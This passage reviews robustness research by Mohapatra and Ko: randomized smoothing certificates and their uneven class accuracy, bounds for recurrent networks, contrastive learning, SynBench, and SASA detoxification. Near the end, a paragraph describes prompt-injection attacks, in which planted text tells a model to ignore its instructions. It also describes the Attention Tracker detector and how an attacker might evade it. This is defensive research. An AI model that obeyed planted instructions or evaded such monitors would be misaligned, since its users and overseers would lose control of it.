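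Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability, 99.9% in Mohapatra's experiments. Sampling also caps the radius at around 4σ, because you can't establish from a finite number of votes that p is extremely close to 1. A large radius therefore requires a lot of noise. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Certifying one image can take running the network hundreds of thousands of times.

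### What the gradient adds

A vote share gives little information about what happens in any particular direction. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that a certificate has to hold for every smoothed classifier that fits the measurements. Each new measurement rules out some of these classifiers, so the certified region can only grow. The paper adds the gradient of the vote share as a measurement, which gives the direction in which the share rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

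Suppose again that σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The network with the flat boundary has the steepest gradient possible with this vote share. If the measured gradient is that steep, no other network fits, and the certified region grows from a ball of radius 0.64 to everything on the image's side of the boundary. If the gradient is zero, a flat boundary is impossible. The worst remaining case is a slab with the image in the middle and a wall 1.64σ away on either side, which raises the certified ℓ2 radius to about 0.82. In general, the region extends furthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction.

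The ℓ2 radius depends only on the worst direction, and the old formula was already near-optimal there. For ℓ1, the corners of the ball are changes to a single pixel value. If the gradient is spread over many pixel values, a change to one of them is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the certified region extends further in that direction. For a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the true safe ℓ1 distance is √3072, or about 55, times the safe ℓ2 distance. The vote share alone certifies the same radius in both norms, but adding the gradient recovers the full ℓ1 distance.

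Estimating the whole gradient vector from votes would take about 10 billion noisy copies for one CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. But for ℓ1 and ℓ2, the formulas use only the gradient's length and its largest component. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated the length from the dot product of two independent, noisy estimates of the vector. This reduced the number of copies to 200,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet.

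They tested the method on classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained. The share of images with a certificate rose only marginally for ℓ2 but substantially for ℓ1 and for ℓ2 changes to the red channel alone. Most of the gain was at small radii. Smoothing with uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 results but does poorly for ℓ2, so the new method is mainly useful when one classifier has to resist several kinds of perturbation.

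The certified ℓ∞ radius grew only slightly, and even that took four million copies of each image. The usual ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes 0.012, or about three steps of an 8-bit colour channel. Other researchers had proved that vote shares alone can't certify large ℓ∞ radii for high-dimensional images without a heavy loss of accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that this limit doesn't apply in principle if you also know all the higher derivatives, since together these determine the smoothed classifier exactly. But estimating even the first derivative takes a very large number of samples, and they called their method "only a proof-of-concept".

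### The hidden cost

They also warned that a prediction can be highly robust and consistently wrong, and smoothing itself can make it wrong. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line and a second class has everything else. For an input at 1, half of the noisy copies land to the right of the interval and a few overshoot it on the left. The first class gets less than half of the votes and loses that point. With σ = 1, its region shrinks to about ±0.93, and with σ = 1.4 to about ±0.48. With σ = 1.5, even the centre gives it only

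Φ(1/1.5) − Φ(−1/1.5) ≈ 0.495

of the votes. The class has disappeared, although the original network classified every point correctly.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that every bounded region shrinks in this way once σ is large enough. The shrinking is worse in higher dimensions, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In a two-class problem, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. They calculated that, for images on the usual pixel scale, a class whose region lies within the volume of the training data has no certifiable points once σ reaches about 0.71. Earlier work had used values of σ up to 1.

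Unbounded regions also shrink, by an amount proportional to σ, if they fit inside a narrow enough cone. For CIFAR-10, that cone can be almost as wide as a half-space, with sides up to 83° from its axis.

To test whether a real network's "cat" region has such a shape, Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy class by class. They began with networks trained without noise. On CIFAR-10, the original network's accuracy ranged from 78% for the worst class to 96% for the best. After smoothing with σ = 0.25, accuracy was 0% for at least eight of the ten classes and 72% for the best.

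That test is hard, because a network that wasn't trained on noisy images may give nearly all of them the same label. The standard remedy is to add the same noise to the training images, and the CIFAR-10 results below are for networks trained this way. The third column gives the average certified radius over correctly classified images only. The fourth gives the average over all images, counting each wrong answer as zero.

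| σ | Worst and best class accuracy | Radius, correct images | Radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% and 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% and 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% and 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% and 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% and 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% and 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Overall accuracy, which is the last column divided by the one before it, falls from about 82% to about 18%. The radius for correct images keeps growing as accuracy falls, so reporting only that radius makes a nearly useless classifier look like the most robust one. In one comparison at σ = 1, the smoothed classifier recognised 68% of ships and 22% of cats.

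Training with noise helps a great deal but doesn't remove the problem. It pushes the boundaries of compact classes outwards, which offsets some of the shrinkage. The two effects don't cancel exactly, and with a lot of noise a compact class can expand too far, into regions that belong to neighbouring classes.

One possible explanation was that training with a single noisy copy of each image represents the noise too crudely, so Mohapatra and colleagues tried more copies. At σ = 0.5, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 46% with one copy to 51% with ten and 52% with 25, but fell to 0% with 50. They concluded that users should avoid large values of σ and that training noise should depend on the shape of the data.

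The theorems show that shrinkage can happen, and the experiments show that accuracy becomes very uneven. The evidence that shrinkage causes the unevenness is weaker. Heavy noise also destroys detail, which probably lowers accuracy more for cats, which are easy to confuse with other animals, than for ships. The experiments don't separate this loss of detail from the effect of shrinkage.

### Remedies and generative models

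Later work tries to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the loss to base classifiers that handle Gaussian noise poorly, and works on a version of smoothing in which a diffusion model removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to vary the noise level σ between inputs, which is closer to what Mohapatra and colleagues recommended. This is difficult because the radius formula is valid only if σ is the same at every point in the ball. Higher average accuracy does not guarantee a smaller gap between classes, so the class-by-class test is still worth running.

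Smoothing's main advantage is still that it works on large networks of any design. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), co-written by Emmanouil Seferis, extends it to generative models, where most defences come with no guarantee. Votes are easy to count when there are ten classes, but a model that writes sentences may never give the same answer twice. Sorting the answers into a few categories, such as harmful and harmless, makes counting possible again, though the guarantee then also depends on the sorting. Researchers have also tried smoothing on models that predict paths, as in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026).

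### Molecular simulation

Mohapatra moved from robustness to molecular simulation when joining Jaakkola's group. ML Anthology lists three papers Mohapatra wrote with Jaakkola, all on that subject. One, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, uses neural networks to speed up optimisation in the simulations. Another, *Symmetry-Driven Discovery of Dynamical Variables in Molecular Simulations* (Mohapatra, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025), uses symmetry to look for variables that describe how a molecule moves. Mohapatra's doctoral thesis, on steering generative models, followed in 2026.

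## Ko: recurrent networks, tighter bounds and the quality of representations

The certificates described so far are for networks that receive their whole input at once. In 2019, many networks for speech and text were recurrent, which means they processed their input in sequence. Ching-Yun Ko's first paper with Weng and Daniel was about certifying these networks.

According to Ko's page, *Ching-Yun (Irene) Ko @ MIT*, Ko did no research during four years at Wuhan University's mathematics school, "only drama, basketball, and maths". Ko then took a research master's degree at the University of Hong Kong with Ngai Wong and Kim Batselier. They worked on tensor decomposition, which compresses large arrays of numbers into products of small ones, and on system identification, which models a system from its inputs and outputs. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) dates from the end of the master's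 degree and gives Ko's affiliation as Hong Kong. Zhaoyang Lyu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was an equal lead author. Ko then moved to MIT.

### POPQORN

A recurrent network reads a sequence one frame at a time, where a frame might be a word or a strip of an image. It carries information forward in a vector called the hidden state. In the simplest kind, the hidden state after frame k is

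a(k) = σ(W a(k−1) + U x(k) + b),

where σ is an activation function such as tanh. The weights W and U and the constant b are the same at every step, and the class scores depend only on the last hidden state.

Written out over m steps, this is a network of m layers with shared weights and a new piece of input at each layer. Fast-Lin and CROWN assume that all the input enters at the first layer. POPQORN starts at the last step and replaces each activation with a bounding line, which gives a bound on the score that is linear in a(m−1) and x(m). It keeps the x(m) term and repeats the substitution on a(m−1), continuing back to the fixed initial state. The final bound has one linear term per frame. If every frame can move by up to ε, each term can lower the bound by at most ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. The weights are the same at every step, but the range of each neuron's input changes,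 so each step needs its own bounding lines.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are harder. They use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes:

c(k) = f·c(k−1) + i·g and a(k) = o·tanh(c(k)).

Here f, i and o are gates, g is the new content, and c is a second memory called the cell state. The gates and the new content depend on the current frame and the previous hidden state. Each product therefore contains two quantities that vary together, and a line in one variable can't account for both.

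POPQORN encloses each product between two planes. Suppose v and z each range from −1 to 1. The product sigmoid(v)·tanh(z) then lies between −0.557 and 0.557, so the simplest valid bounds are two constants 1.11 apart. But it is also true over the whole range that

0.381z − 0.182 ≤ sigmoid(v)·tanh(z) ≤ 0.381z + 0.182,

and these planes are only 0.36 apart. They happen to be level in the v direction, but in general the planes tilt both ways, and POPQORN finds them by gradient descent. Once every product has its planes, the bound is linear again and passes back through time as before. The same approach works for gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

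Ko and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, feeding each digit to the network in 4, 7 or 14 frames. The table gives average ℓ∞ results for networks with 32 hidden neurons. CLEVER is Weng's sampled estimate, adapted to sequences.

| Network | Frames | Certified radius | CLEVER score | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 |
| Simple recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 |
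| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 |

The certified radius fell by more than half from 4 frames to 14, while the attack distance rose slightly. This is probably because each step adds slack to the bounds and the slack accumulates, not because longer networks are more fragile. The CLEVER scores are closer to the attack distances but are not guarantees. For ℓ1 perturbations of the simple network with 7 frames, the average score (3.20) was higher than the average distance of a successful attack (2.94). The certificates were also slow to compute. A thousand LSTM inputs took about four hours with 4 frames and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors.

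POPQORN can also certify one frame at a time, holding the others fixed. Ko and colleagues used this to look for the inputs that matter most, on the assumption that a small certified radius marks a sensitive frame. In one experiment, an LSTM classified digits from pen strokes, with each point recorded as a displacement from the point before. For a "1", the starting point had a large radius, which makes sense because moving the start of the stroke doesn't change the digit. Later points generally had larger radii than earlier ones. The paper's explanation is that moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it. But an early frame's bound also gets looser because it passes through more steps, and this alone could produce much of the same pattern, though not the starting point's large radius.

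The last experiment used an LSTM that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. In a question about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest radii, as was "mountain" in a question about a location. These examples are plausible but few. The radii measure distance between word vectors, so the certificate covers replacing a word only if the new word's vector is within the radius of the old word's vector.

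### Fastened CROWN

Bounds for ordinary networks were also loose, and linear programming was one way to tighten them. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fastened CROWN* that a linear program often gives no tighter bound than CROWN's formula. If each activation has one line above it and one below, and every bound in the network uses the same lines, the formula already gives the linear program's optimum. Tightening the bound further requires more lines per neuron or better ones.

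Their method, FROWN, adjusts the slope of each lower line by gradient steps to improve the bound, whereas CROWN sets it by a fixed rule. FROWN can also use different lines for the same neuron when bounding different later neurons. With more than two layers, the search is generally non-convex, so it may miss the best slopes. The proof still holds because every slope FROWN considers gives a valid bound.

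In the two-neuron example at radius 0.8, CROWN's rule set the first neuron's slope to 1, which gave a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. For a slope s between 0.8125 and 1, the bound is 0.7 − 0.6s, so gradient steps reduce s. Below 0.8125, the bound is s − 0.6, which falls as s decreases. The best slope is therefore 0.8125, which gives a bound of about 0.21. Choosing the best slope at every radius raises the certified radius from 0.83 to 0.89.

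The table gives average certified ℓ∞ radii and the time per image on the same processor. The linear program could use two lower lines for each ReLU and up to three lines on each side of a sigmoid. The motor networks diagnose faults in electric drives.

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program | FROWN time | Linear program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 12 × 20 ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
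| Motor, 12 × 20 sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.7 s | 153 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 20 ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 sigmoid | 0.0131 | 0.0166 | 0.0153 | 45 s | 1,860 s |
| MNIST, 7 × 100 ReLU | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | – | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

The linear program usually certified slightly larger radii than FROWN on ReLU networks, while FROWN did better on most sigmoid networks and was always faster. On one sigmoid network, the linear program's average ℓ2 radius was 23% smaller than CROWN's. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the solver may have failed to converge or that the random choice of test images caused the gap.

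FROWN's advantage over CROWN tends to grow with depth. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where the linear program was too slow to use, FROWN enlarged the ℓ∞ radius by 4% with four ReLU layers and 9% with eight, but by only 1% with six, where the ℓ2 radius shrank slightly. With eight sigmoid layers, it enlarged the ℓ∞ radius by 38%.

The later verifier α,β-CROWN combines this kind of slope tuning with branch and bound.

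### Representational robustness

Ko's later work at MIT moved from studying a network's answers to studying its representations, the vectors of internal features it computes from inputs. Developers now build many applications on one pretrained network and train only a small classifier for each, so a weakness in the representations can affect all of them.

In the thesis, Ko defines representational robustness as robustness, "or generally trustworthy properties", in a network's hidden space. The notice for the May 2024 defence names accuracy and fairness among these properties. This definition is too broad to give a single quantity to measure, and the thesis uses it to connect three projects. In one, Ko and Mohapatra found that randomized smoothing treats classes unequally. Ko counts the class scores as the representation for that project. The other two concern how to train representations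 and how to evaluate them.

### Contrastive learning and nearest neighbours

Contrastive learning trains a representation without labels. It takes an image, makes an altered copy (by cropping or recolouring, for example), and trains the network to give the two similar vectors while keeping other images' vectors away. If s₀ is the dot product of the image's vector with its copy's, and s₁ to s_N are the dot products with N other images, the usual loss is

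−log[exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))].

In *Revisiting Contrastive Learning through the Lens of Neighborhood Component Analysis*, Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues (2021) connected contrastive learning to neighbourhood component analysis, a 2004 method that does use labels. The method picks a neighbour for each point at random, with probability proportional to exp(−d²) for a neighbour at distance d. Training raises the probability that the neighbour has the same label. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product, so after a rescaling, the probability of picking the altered copy is exactly the fraction in the contrastive loss.

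Contrastive learning is therefore neighbourhood component analysis in which each image has only one known neighbour, which is certain to belong to the same class. Ko and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. One new loss uses several altered copies of each image. Another blends a copy with a different image. If the blend is half and half, for instance, the network is trained to pick it as a neighbour about half the time. To improve robustness, they added a term that treats an adversarially perturbed image as another copy and gives extra weight to images that the network separates poorly.

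They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained one linear layer on top for each dataset. The starting loss in the table is an earlier loss that corrects for "other" images that belong to the same class and emphasises difficult ones. "Attacked" means accuracy under a one-step gradient attack.

| Training loss | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
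| Usual contrastive loss | 53.7% | 25.2% | 76.3% | 43.5% |
| Starting loss | 56.8% | 31.0% | 77.2% | 48.4% |
| Starting loss with blends | 59.9% | 32.1% | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| Starting loss with adversarial term | 56.2% | 40.1% | 76.4% | 59.3% |
| Starting loss with both | 59.4% | 41.0% | 78.8% | 59.5% |

The blends, which come from the link to neighbourhood component analysis, mainly raise ordinary accuracy. Nearly all the robustness comes from the adversarial term, and a simpler version of that term already existed. The attack was also very weak, with a size of 0.002, or about half a step in an 8-bit colour channel if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The results show that a representation can remain somewhat robust on a dataset it was not trained on, but they give much weaker assurance than a certificate would.

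### Grading representations with synthetic data

Developers usually evaluate a pretrained network by testing it on dozens of datasets. This is expensive, and a low score may reflect a biased dataset rather than a poor network. Ko worked on an alternative during a summer internship at IBM. The first version was *SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022), and *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

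SynBench gives the network a classification problem whose best solution is known. It generates images of Gaussian noise in two classes, one slightly brighter on average than the other. If each class mean is at distance s from the midpoint between them, the best possible classifier is linear and has accuracy Φ(s), the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. SynBench uses 50 values of s, from 0.1 to 5, so the best accuracy ranges from about 54% to almost 100%.

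For each value, it runs the images through the pretrained network and fits a Gaussian to each class of representations. It then finds the best linear classifier for these Gaussians and records its accuracy. It also records the average distance of correctly classified points from the boundary, divided by the class mean's distance from it. For the raw images, both numbers follow from theory. At s = 1, the accuracy is 84% and the average relative distance is 1.29.

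For each accuracy threshold from 70% upwards, SynBench averages the relative distances over all 50 problems, counting a problem as zero if its accuracy is below the threshold. The score is the area under the resulting curve divided by the same area for the raw images. A score near 1 means the representation preserves nearly all the separation between the classes. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 0.33, and a tiny one scored 0.01. A variant of the score uses a classifier designed to resist perturbations up to a size ε.

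Ko and colleagues compared the SynBench scores of five networks with their average accuracy on 27 real tasks. The correlation was 0.79 with about 2,000 synthetic images, 0.89 with 8,000 and 0.92 with 33,000. Rival measures computed on the same synthetic data reached 0.46 to 0.55 with 2,000 images, but two of them also passed 0.9 with 33,000. SynBench's main advantage is therefore that it needs less data and time.

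The correlation of 0.92 rests on only five networks, whose average accuracies all lie between 72.6% and 75.5%, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.99. Adding four more networks gave a correlation of 0.88, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.97. The score is much less reliable on individual tasks. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for recognising cars but −0.50 for CIFAR-100 and −0.64 for flowers, and it was negative for seven of the 27 tasks. Ko and colleagues reply that the real tasks also rank the networks differently, so no single score could match them all. That fairly defends the score as a general check, but someone choosing a network for a particular task should test it on that task.

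The noise also differs from photographs, whose neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. SynBench ranked ViT-B/16 above the larger ViT-L/16, although the larger network does better on 23 of the 27 tasks. When Ko and colleagues generated noise with correlated neighbouring pixels, the two networks tied on the basic score, and the larger one scored higher on the versions that allow for perturbations. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of noise, and choosing it well takes some knowledge of the real data that the method was meant to do without.

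The score can also be used to choose how much perturbation to allow for when training the final linear layer. For ViT-B/16, the score peaked at ε = 0.2. Training the layer at that setting raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, and slightly raised accuracy on clean images. This approach didn't work for the tiny transformer, whose scores were close to zero at every setting.

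### Language models and IBM

Ko also worked with Daniel on language models. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) introduces SASA, a method for making a model's text less toxic without retraining the model or running a second one. SASA fits a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's representations. As the model generates text, SASA tracks which side of the boundary the text is on and how far from it, and adjusts the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of one) to steer the text away from the toxic side.

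The experiments used GPT2-L, Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-Instruct (8 billion), all small by current standards, on three sets of prompts. SASA reduced toxicity significantly compared with the original models and performed about as well as the best existing methods. It does not guarantee that any particular output is harmless, and its effectiveness is limited by how well a linear boundary separates the two kinds of text. It also needs access to the model's internal representations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

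Ko's work on prompt injection is closer to the early robustness work. In this kind of attack, text planted in a language model's input instructs the model to ignore its original instructions. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Tracker*, found that the attack shifts the focus of certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on, from the original instruction to the planted one. Their detector looks for this shift and needs no training. It improved AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates attacks from normal inputs, by up to 10% over existing detectors. An attacker who knows which heads it monitors might still find a way to evade it.

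*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which Ko co-authored, is an open-source toolkit for combining and comparing methods of steering language models, including methods that change the generation process, as SASA does. *ImReasoner* (Ko, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses the task of connecting several facts scattered through a long text. Ko and colleagues found that a model's memory retrieves the wrong passages more often as irrelevant material accumulates, and they developed a way to remove such material while the model is running.

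Ko is a research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, and works mainly on trustworthy machine learning, according to *Ching-Yun Ko (Irene)*, an undated biography from National Taiwan University.
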